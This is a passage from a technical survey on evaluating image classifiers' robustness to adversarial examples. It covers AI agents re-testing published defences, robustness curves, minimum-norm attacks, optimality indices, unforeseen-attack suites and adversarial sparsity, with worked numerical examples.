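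Stronger models had already done better by the time of the final paper. Claude Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises (79% versus 75%), but it broke more than twice as many of the real defences (30% versus 13%). The benchmark's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models released since then are much better at long programming tasks, so 37% is probably well below what agents can achieve now.

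Researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences, and a model might have seen these in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the paper describing the attack did not significantly raise its success rate.

The attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, designers can have agents attack a defence before publishing it, and readers can do the same once the code is available. Defensive distillation's reported figures stood for about eight months. With routine automated re-tests, similarly inflated figures might last only days or never appear.

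Designers may come to rely too much on an agent's failure to break a defence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. An agent that writes a new attack for each defence is harder to evade than a fixed set such as AutoAttack, but it can still fail because the defence's code is old or complicated. A published figure that the agent fails to lower becomes more credible only if the agent got the defence running, obtained useful gradients and passed the same checks as a human attacker.

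## Measuring over a range of budgets

The re-tests described above showed how many adversarial examples earlier attacks had missed within a fixed budget, but not how the results change when an attacker may alter an image by more or less. A robustness curve shows this by plotting robust accuracy or adversarial error against the perturbation budget. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the name, plotted adversarial error, which rises with the budget, but most of the studies below plot robust accuracy, which falls as the budget grows.

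### Drawing the curve

An image's minimum distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err. It is zero if the classifier already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose minimum distance is larger than ε.

Suppose five test images have minimum distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255, and it reaches zero at 14/255. The five distances also determine the accuracy at every other budget.

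Dong and colleagues find the distances either with minimum-norm attacks, which search for them directly, or by running a binary search on ε for each image with an ordinary fixed-budget attack such as PGD. If the distance lies between 0 and 16/255, for example, the evaluator first attacks at 8/255. If that attack succeeds, the evaluator tries 4/255 next, and if it fails, 12/255. Four attempts narrow the distance to an interval of 1/255.

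If an attack doesn't find the smallest change that causes an error, the distance it returns is too large. The measured accuracy curve therefore lies on or above the true one at every budget, just as accuracy measured at a single budget is an upper bound on the true accuracy there.

Some evaluators run a fixed-budget attack at several budgets and plot the results, but the curve can be wrong if the attack fails at some of those budgets. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers for images from paper ballots. With the cross-entropy version of APGD, one classifier's accuracy was 0% at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. True accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack at 255/255 had failed. With the DLR loss, accuracy fell steadily for every model.

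A curve drawn from minimum distances can never rise, so it cannot show this warning sign. Evaluators can still check that the attack succeeds on every image when the budget is unlimited. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) recorded success rates with no limit on perturbation size for 102 implementations of published attacks. One implementation succeeded on only 42.9% of images in the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, so its curve would have been a poor measure of the classifiers' robustness.

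### How a minimum-norm attack works

The attack that Carlini and Wagner used against defensive distillation minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss. The right weight differs from image to image, and finding it takes many runs. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adapt projected gradient descent so that the budget changes at every step:

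1. Compute the correct class's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any other class. A negative lead means that the classifier is wrong.
2. Adjust the budget. Until the attack has found an adversarial example, estimate the remaining distance to the decision boundary by dividing the lead by the size of its gradient, as if the classifier were linear. After that, shrink the budget by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the classifier, and enlarge it by a small percentage whenever it doesn't.
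3. Take one gradient step that lowers the lead, and project the result back into the new budget.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments, and return the closest adversarial example found.

Suppose the lead is 2, and changing every colour value by one step in the best direction lowers it by 0.25. The first estimate of the distance is then 8/255. If the attack first succeeds at 10/255 and the adjustment is 10%, the budget shrinks to 9/255 and then to 8.1/255. If the classifier is right again at that point, the budget grows to about 8.9/255. The image keeps crossing the boundary in this way until the adjustments become too small to matter.

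One run of a minimum-norm attack gives an image's distance to the decision boundary, and therefore whether the image counts as an error at each budget. However, the attack finds only one point on the boundary, and another may be closer. Minimum-norm attacks rely on gradients, as PGD does, so they need the same checks for gradient masking.

### Curves that cross

Risse and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 classifiers that shared one small network design but differed in training. Their adversarial errors were:

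| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Training on a provable error bound | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training with wider margins | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Wider margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training was the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. It beat training on a provable bound by 5 points at the smaller budget and trailed it by 19 points at the larger one. Both budgets are within the range that researchers use for CIFAR-10, so they could have made either method look better by their choice of ε.

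Risse and colleagues used only PGD for these figures. A stronger attack might narrow the 19-point gap by finding more errors in the provably trained classifier. The networks were also weak by current standards, since the best had a robust accuracy of 27% at 8/255.

Risse and colleagues also prove that the order of two classifiers can change any number of times as the budget varies. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower error at every budget in the second.

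The idea of the proof works with seven points on a line. Class 0 has two points at −5.5 and two at −7.5. Class 1 has one point at 4.5 and two at 6.5. The left classifier puts its boundary at −4 and the right classifier puts its boundary at 4, so both label all seven points correctly. An attacker with a budget of at most 4 can push only class 0 points across the left boundary and only class 1 points across the right one. Whoever designs the data can therefore decide separately when each classifier starts to fail:

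| Budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the left classifier | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Errors of the right classifier | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The left classifier is better at budgets 1 and 3, and the right one at 2 and 4. Adding more points would produce more reversals, so even tests at ten budgets can't rule out a different ranking at budgets in between. However, the proof uses data made for the purpose and doesn't show how often real classifiers behave like this.

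Some crossings do not matter in practice. Dong and colleagues found that the training method TRADES gave higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but lower accuracy at 0.15. The larger budget (about 38/255) exceeds half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes (0.135), so no classifier could be perfectly robust at that budget. Someone choosing between the two methods can probably ignore this crossing.

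Whether two curves cross can also depend on how distance is measured. For a linear classifier with weights w, an image's distance to the boundary is the size of its score divided by the ℓ2 norm of w for ℓ2 distance, or by the sum of the weights' absolute values for ℓ∞ distance. Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ therefore multiplies every distance on the curve by the same factor, which is 1 for weights (1, 0) and about 0.71 for weights (1, 1). Because this factor can differ between classifiers, two curves that cross in ℓ2 may not cross in ℓ∞, and Risse and colleagues construct such a case.

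For other classifiers, even the shape of the error curve can change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a curved boundary. The ℓ2 error jumps from 0% to 100% at a budget of 1, while the ℓ∞ error climbs in several steps because the points' ℓ∞ distances from the boundary differ from one another.

### Training for one budget

Adversarial training uses a particular ε, which may explain why some curves fall steeply beyond it. If training moves the decision boundary just outside the budget, the classifier scores well at that budget but has little protection against slightly larger changes. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), which had been trained at ε = 0.1 and whose curves changed slope at about that value. They say only that the change "could be a sign of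 overfitting", and the curves for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs did not show it.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, from August 2026, gives a clearer example. It trained the same small network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and tested each version with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
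| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained at 0.1 lost nearly all its accuracy when the budget doubled to 0.2. A test at 0.1 alone would have shown almost no sign of this, because the two adversarially trained networks were only 2.3 points apart at that budget, compared with 60 points at 0.2.

The study concludes that robustness does not transfer across budgets, but its figures support this only when the test budget is larger than the training budget. The network trained at 0.2 was also slightly more accurate at 0.1 than the network trained at 0.1. Its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower, so the two accuracy curves must cross somewhere between 0 and 0.1. The study used one network design and one attack, and accuracy may not fall this steeply with larger models or photographs.

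### Comparing attacks by the area under the curve

The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack may perform well at one value of ε and poorly at others, so its success rate at a single budget is a weak basis for choosing it. They compare attacks by the area under the robust-accuracy curve. For the same classifier, a smaller area means a better attack, because the attack needs smaller budgets to reduce accuracy.

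The area under a complete curve equals the average minimum distance. In the example of five images, accuracy is 80% over the first 3 steps, 60% over the next 2, 40% over the next 4 and 20% over the last 5. The area is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2, which is also the average of the five minimum distances, 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14.

An area of 6.2 may be a good result for an attack on one classifier and a poor one on another, depending on how accurate and robust the classifier is. *AttackBench* therefore compares each attack with the best result known for the same classifier. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which *AttackBench* first called local optimality, is

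AOI = (c × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (c × ε₀ − area for the frontier),

where c is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The product c × ε₀ is the area that would result if the attack never succeeded within ε₀. An attack that matches the frontier scores 100%, and one that finds nothing scores 0%.

If the frontier distances are the five above, c × ε₀ is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0, 4, 6, 9 and 14, which is one step worse than the frontier on two images. Its area is 6.6 and its AOI is (11.2 − 6.6) / (11.2 − 6.2) = 92%.

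Cinà and colleagues tested their 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. No attack had an average AOI of 100%. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the best was a targeted version of APGD, with 97.6%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so they combined it with a search for the smallest successful budget. This combination still beat attacks designed to find minimum distances.

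An attack's implementation often mattered more than the choice of attack. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in a widely used library. The library ran five random starts by default, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy by default, while the library's version used the DLR loss. Two papers that report results "under APGD" may therefore have used attacks of very different strength.

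Like other comparisons between attacks, the AOI cannot detect adversarial examples that every attack missed, so a score of 100% does not prove that an attack found the smallest possible changes.

### Thirty models and four distances

The largest recent study of robustness curves is by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They measured curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with 1,000 images for each. Most of the models had been trained against ℓ∞ changes, and the others against ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or a combination.

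Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including the one from Pintor and colleagues and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget in the same way. Some attacks work only for certain distances. Each could target the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and most could restart from five random points. A single run used up to 1,000 queries per image.

Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues selected a smaller set of attacks for each distance. They built each set by repeatedly adding the queries that raised the average AOI most per query, until it used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. In the largest set for ℓ∞, the new version of APGD used 7,500 of the 12,000 queries. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, where the average AOI was within 0.4 points of the average for the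 first 17.

#### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack gives accuracy at one budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. On the 13 test models, the 12,000-query sets had an AOI at least as high as AutoAttack's for all 13 in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. Where a curve flattens as it falls, a straight line between two of its points lies above it, so the interpolation may explain part of AutoAttack's lower AOI.

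The accuracies at the reference budgets need no interpolation. At these budgets the results were:

| Distance | Average change in accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Test models with equal or lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. On each of the 30 models, accuracy under the new attacks was at most 0.5 points lower and at most 0.9 points higher than under AutoAttack. Because the two sets of attacks were selected in different ways, this close agreement supports AutoAttack's results at the ℓ∞ reference budgets for models of this kind.

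The largest improvement in ℓ2 was on an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ changes, whose accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under the new set. AutoAttack used about 2,200 queries per image on this model and the new set used 12,000, but 4,000 were enough to reach 16.8%. For the four CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes, the two results differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack's ℓ2 figures therefore seem least reliable for models trained against a different distance.

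All the attacks in the new pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack remains the safer choice when the type of defence is unknown, because it includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

#### How the rankings moved

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at each of ten budgets to see how much the ranking depends on the budget. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places over the range. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

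These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem. At very large budgets nearly all accuracies are close to zero, so with 1,000 images, a difference of one or two can change a model's rank. The counts also include changes at budgets below the reference value. For ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the reference budget.

The ranking of two models reversed more clearly under ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10. At the reference budget of 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ changes had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together had 58.9%. The second model's accuracy started lower but fell more slowly as the budget grew, so it was more accurate at larger budgets. Measuring only at 0.5 would not have shown this.

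### Ranking defences without a reference budget

Scionis and colleagues propose a second index to replace the ranking at one budget. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance that any model in the pool achieves. The curve drawn from these distances is the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary classifier that handles every image as well as the best model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

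DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

Both areas extend to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Every model's curve has also reached zero by that budget, so the numerator is the model's average minimum distance. Ranking models by DOI is therefore the same as ranking them by average minimum distance. Adding a very robust model to the pool lowers every other model's score by the same percentage and doesn't change their order.

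For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the setting that researchers study most, ranking models by the DOI, which uses the whole curve, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. No model moved by more than two places, although the model in third place rose to first.

For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, by contrast, a model trained against ℓ1 changes ranked 14th at the reference budget but third by DOI. The model trained against three kinds of change rose from 16th to seventh, just ahead of the one that had beaten it by 12 points at a budget of 0.5. Their DOIs were nearly equal, at 60.4% and 59.5%, although the two models differ greatly at both small and large budgets. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show where along the curve a model is robust, and they advise users to consider which budgets matter for their purpose.

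Comparing the curves can also save computation. Suppose a developer has tested an established model with 12,000 queries per image and a new candidate with 4,000. More queries can only lower the candidate's curve, so if that curve already lies below the established model's everywhere, the developer can reject the candidate without further tests. This worked for one of the CIFAR-10 pairs in ℓ∞. But the developer can't accept a candidate because it looks better after 4,000 queries, since it may look worse after 12,000.

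### Median distance and adversarial hypervolume

An older summary is the median minimum distance, the budget at which half of the images are misclassified. It is less sensitive than the average to a few images that are very hard to attack, but it describes only one point on the curve. Dong and colleagues report both medians and accuracies at 8/255, and the two measures can rank defences differently. Under one iterative attack, a defence that adds random noise had a median of 0.018 and an accuracy of 23.5%, while a provably trained model had a median of 0.016 and an accuracy of 34.3%. The noise defence was more accurate at about 4/255 but much less accurate at 8/255.

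Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, go further and replace accuracy with confidence. At each of ten budgets up to a maximum such as 8/255, they attack an image and record the probability p that the classifier still assigns to the correct class. With m classes, they convert it to

1 + log p / log m,

and count negative values as zero. The result is 1 if p = 1 and 0 if p = 1/m. The adversarial hypervolume is approximately the area under this quantity, averaged over the images.

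Hypervolume can distinguish two classifiers with the same accuracy when one is barely right and the other is confidently right. It can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. In the ℓ∞ tests, a model with 72.35% accuracy under attack had a hypervolume of 0.70, while one with 60.27% had 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that the more accurate model may be less confident in general, which may even be a sign of greater robustness.

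Hypervolume is hard to interpret as a measure of robustness for two reasons. First, misclassified images can add to it. With ten classes, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.3 adds 0.48 to the measure at that budget, even if a wrong class gets 0.4. Second, rescaling a classifier's logits, which changes its confidence but none of its answers, would change the hypervolume without changing the robustness curve.

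### Two classifiers, six comparisons

A simple example shows how much depends on the summary. Suppose classifier A's robust accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% with no attack to zero at 12/255, and classifier B's falls from 60% to zero at 20/255. With ε in steps of 1/255, the curves are

A: 80 − 6.67ε

B: 60 − 3ε

They cross where 20 = 3.67ε, at about 5.5/255, where both classifiers have an accuracy of about 44%. Below that budget A is better, and above it B is. The areas in this table are also in steps of 1/255:

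| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 4/255 | 53.3% | 48.0% | A |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 26.7% | 36.0% | B |
| Median distance | 4.5/255 | 3.3/255 | A |
| Area up to 4/255 | 2.67 | 2.16 | A |
| Area up to 8/255 | 4.27 | 3.84 | A |
| Area over the full range | 4.80 | 6.00 | B |

B is more than 9 points better at 8/255, but A has the larger area up to that budget because its lead at small budgets outweighs B's lead at larger ones. A's area remains larger until the range extends to about 10.9/255, after which B's is larger.

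Budgets above 12/255, where A no longer gets any image right, account for 0.96 of B's total lead of 1.20 over the full range. That part of the lead should count only if such large changes still leave the true label intact. In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, some changes at 8/255 already did not, and the share would probably be higher at 16/255. An area over the full range therefore gives a classifier credit for keeping its answer on images that people can no longer label reliably.

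B would also have the higher DOI. The area under whichever curve is higher at each budget is 6.55. The defence frontier for these two models has at least that area, so A's DOI is at most 73% and B's at most 92%. If a third model raised the frontier's area to 8, the scores would fall to 60% and 75%, although neither A nor B had changed. A DOI of 75% can therefore be interpreted only with the list of models in the pool.

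Accuracy at 8/255 puts all the weight on one budget, while the area under the accuracy curve weights every budget in its range equally. The mathematics does not require either weighting. Using a summary index means choosing a range of budgets instead of a single budget and, if the index is relative to other models, choosing which models to compare against. These choices can change which of two classifiers ranks higher only if their curves cross. If one classifier's curve lies above the other's at every budget, then accuracy at any ε, the median distance and the area over any range all favour that classifier or show a tie.

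## Testing other perturbations and the most vulnerable inputs

A robustness curve covers many budgets but only one way of measuring a change. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences depends on which ℓp distance the evaluator picks, and some harmless changes are large in every ℓp distance. Fog, for example, alters nearly every pixel of a street scene, yet a person still recognises the street. An evaluator therefore has to test a classifier on foggy images to find out how well it classifies them.

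### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed a score for attacks that a defence's designers did not train against. They used six attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

- ℓ1 limits the sum of all changes to the colour values.
- Elastic warps the image by shifting its pixels.
- JPEG alters the numbers that describe the image in compressed form.
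- Fog and Snow draw weather over the image.
- Gabor covers the image with a wavy noise pattern.

Like PGD, all six are searches. The snow attack, for example, uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, and ε limits the size of the adjustment. Faint snowflakes adjusted this way exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

Budgets for different attacks are not comparable. At a budget of 8, a network trained against the attack keeps 66.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes (in 8-bit steps) but 41.2% under Snow. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with a defence that knows the attack in advance. They define ATA(A, ε) as the best accuracy under attack A at size ε that adversarial training against A achieves. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a classifier is

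UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)],

where Acc is the classifier's own accuracy under the attack and ε₁ to ε₆ are six budgets chosen for that attack. A score near 100 means that the classifier does about as well as one trained against A.

The six budgets come from a calibration:

1. Find the largest size that barely hurts an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy must stay within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network reaches without an attack.
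2. Find the smallest size that either pushes such a network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Starting from the first size, keep doubling until the second, and measure ATA at each step.
4. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps.

For Gabor, the candidate sizes ran from 6.25 to 3,200, and the calibration kept 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The attacks are only roughly matched in difficulty. At the largest of the six sizes, ATA is 12.9% for ℓ∞, 1.1% for JPEG and 64.7% for Fog, so the fog attack never gets as hard as the others. Kang and colleagues published the budgets and ATA values with their code, *advex-uar*, so that others can score a new classifier without doing adversarial training themselves.

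The range of sizes needs to be wide because scores from a narrow range can vary greatly with the sizes chosen. For Elastic, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5. A classifier with accuracies of 80, 70, 40, 15, 5 and 0 at the same sizes would have a UAR of 100 × 210/402.3, or about 52. The two smallest sizes alone would give a score of 89, and the two largest a score of 6. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the work, warns that too narrow a range can reverse conclusions about robustness. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), an earlier paper by the same team that tested 32 attacks of five types, also stressed the need for a wide range.

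### Whether robustness carries over

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks against eight attacks and scored them all. The last column of this table is the average UAR over the six attacks listed above, none of which these networks met in training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for ℓ∞ | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
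| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

They conclude that defences trained against ℓ∞ changes fail to generalise to other attacks. The table supports a milder claim, because training at ε = 4 tripled the average score against attacks the network had never seen. Raising ε from 4 to 16 increased the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average for the other attacks by almost 5. Choosing between these two networks by ℓ∞ score alone would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on average against the other attacks.

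Some of that fall may have occurred because the second network made more ordinary mistakes, since clean accuracy and the average score both dropped by 11% between the two networks. This doesn't fully explain the fall at ε = 32, where the average score was 25% lower than at ε = 4 but clean accuracy was only 16% lower. The ℓ2 network also had a much higher average score than the ℓ∞ network at ε = 16, although their clean accuracy was similar.

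Training against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which takes less computation and trains on random mixtures of altered images without using attacks, raised an ordinary network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy.

### Newer test suites

In a 2023 rewrite of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks outside the ℓp family, 18 of them new. Their main score, UA2, is a classifier's average accuracy under eight of these. Four are versions of JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor. The others overlay wood grain or coloured polygons ("Kaleidoscope"), shift colours in horizontal bands, or make the image blocky. UA2 is easier to interpret than UAR because it is a plain accuracy, but using one medium size per attack makes it depend on a single budget again.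 Kaufmann and colleagues also define versions with smaller and larger sizes, and checked with human volunteers that images stay recognisable at the medium size.

Some of their ImageNet results, in per cent:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | UA2 | Worst of the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
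| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |

DINOv2, a large network trained first on unlabelled images and then to classify, had the highest UA2 without adversarial training, but its ℓ∞ accuracy was about a quarter of the ConvNeXt-base network's. Accuracy at 4/255 is therefore a poor guide to performance under the other attacks when comparing different designs. It is a better guide within a single design, since adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to at least 10%. Kaufmann and colleagues also found an overall correlation between ℓ∞ robustness and robustness to the other attacks.

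UA2 averages accuracy over eight attacks, so it reflects an attacker who picks one at random. An attacker who could choose would use coloured polygons against the ConvNeXt-base network and reduce its accuracy to at most 2.5%, so under its worst attack the network is barely better than an undefended one.

Random blur or snow is a much weaker test than an optimised attack. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their attacks with ImageNet-C, a standard set of randomly corrupted photographs. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet-C also did well on random versions of the attacks, but their results under the optimised versions looked more like results under ℓp attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained classifiers in 1,440 ways against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, then tested them on 23 types of perturbation. Twelve types are AutoAttack's four attacks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The other 11, including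 blur, snow and JPEG compression, are random, so the study did not test optimised weather effects. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled data sets often did best, ahead of the more popular attention-based designs.

Most methods designed for unforeseen attacks also have a narrower aim than these suites. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that most of this research concerns changes too small to see, although attackers can also use visible ones.

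### No single strongest attack

Even if an evaluator keeps to one ℓp distance, the best attack for one classifier may be a poor choice for another. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested this by taking eight well-known attacks apart, among them PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack. They found six components that an attack designer can choose separately:

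| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss function | 4 |
| Rule for weighting the input values by their influence | 3 |
| Distance (ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) | 3 |
| Random starting point | yes or no |
| Change of variables that keeps pixel values valid | yes or no |
| Method for taking steps | 4 |

Every combination is a working attack, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Sheatsley and colleagues ran them on seven data sets, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Their threat models counted computing time as well as the size of the change, so a slow attack needed smaller changes to rank as high as a fast one. They drew a curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget and ranked the attacks by how close they came to that curve.

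No attack was best everywhere, and the ranking depended on the data, the threat model and whether the model was adversarially trained. A component that helped in one combination could hurt in another. Anyone reporting a success rate under "the strongest known attack" therefore needs evidence that the attack is strong for that kind of data and model. All 576 attacks in the study recombine parts of existing ones and use only ℓp distances, so the results don't show how models handle fog or warping.

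### How hard a successful change is to find

Robust accuracy measures only whether an image has an adversarial example within the budget, so an image with one counts the same as an image with billions. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the adversarial examples around every image. Robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence.

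They propose a measure called adversarial sparsity, which is higher when successful changes are rarer. Counting the changes directly is impossible, so they measure how much freedom an attacker needs to find one. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the method works as follows:

1. Move each of the image's 3,072 colour values up or down by the full budget, at random.
2. Put the 3,072 values in a random order.
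3. Let the attacker reset only the first m values in that order, and run PGD on those.
4. Use binary search to find the smallest m at which the attack succeeds.
5. Repeat with 100 random starting changes and orders, and average the results.

A sparsity of 57 means an attacker must control about 57 of the 3,072 values, while random noise fills the rest. For ℓ2 budgets, Olivier and Raj choose a random direction and measure how wide an angle around it the attacker must search.

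Expected sparsity depends logarithmically on the number of successful changes. If k of the 2³⁰⁷² full-budget changes succeed and are scattered evenly, the expected sparsity is roughly 3,072 − log₂ k, so halving k adds only about 1. Real adversarial examples probably cluster, so this formula is only a guide to the scale and can't be used to count them.

#### Equal accuracy, different sparsity

Three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in the study have the same robust accuracy at 8/255:

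| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rade and Moosavi | 92.08% | 57.5% | 209 |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.58% | 57.5% | 227 |
| Huang and colleagues, averaged weights | 89.17% | 57.5% | 230 |

On the images where an attack can succeed, the attacker needs to control about 10% more colour values against the last classifier than against the first. By the formula for evenly scattered changes, a gap of 21 would mean about two million times fewer successful changes. This makes no difference to an attacker with full access and plenty of time, who needs only one adversarial example, but it could matter to someone who controls only part of the image, for example with a sticker.

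The tie may be due to chance. All the accuracies in this table are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Olivier and Raj measured them on only 240 images. The margin of error would then be about ±6 points, so the classifiers' true robust accuracies could differ by several points.

Sparsity is harder to compare between classifiers whose robust accuracies differ, because Olivier and Raj average it only over images that have an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier has two such images, with sparsities of 300 and 100, for an average of 200. If better training leaves the first image with no adversarial examples, the average falls to 100 even though the classifier has improved. Their results fit this pattern, as a small network with 47.19% robust accuracy had a sparsity of 277, while a much larger one with 65.83% had 202.

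When a defence has no robust accuracy left, every image is vulnerable, so this problem disappears. An undefended network had an ℓ∞ sparsity of 56.8. This rose to 60.1 with fewer colour levels, 77.7 with spatial smoothing, 80.9 with JPEG compression, and 86.6 with smoothing and fewer colour levels combined. Olivier and Raj infer that some "broken" defences block part of the changes that would otherwise succeed. None of these defences raised sparsity for ℓ2 changes, however. Even for ℓ∞ changes the protection is slight at best, since adversarially trained networks scored above 200.

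The evidence for even this slight protection is uncertain, because measured sparsity depends on PGD finding an adversarial perturbation when one exists. These defences process the image in ways that disturb the gradients PGD uses, and Olivier and Raj had to approximate some of them. If the approximation weakens the attack, the attack needs more freedom to succeed and the measured sparsity rises, even if the defence has removed no adversarial perturbations.

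### An audit with relabelled training images

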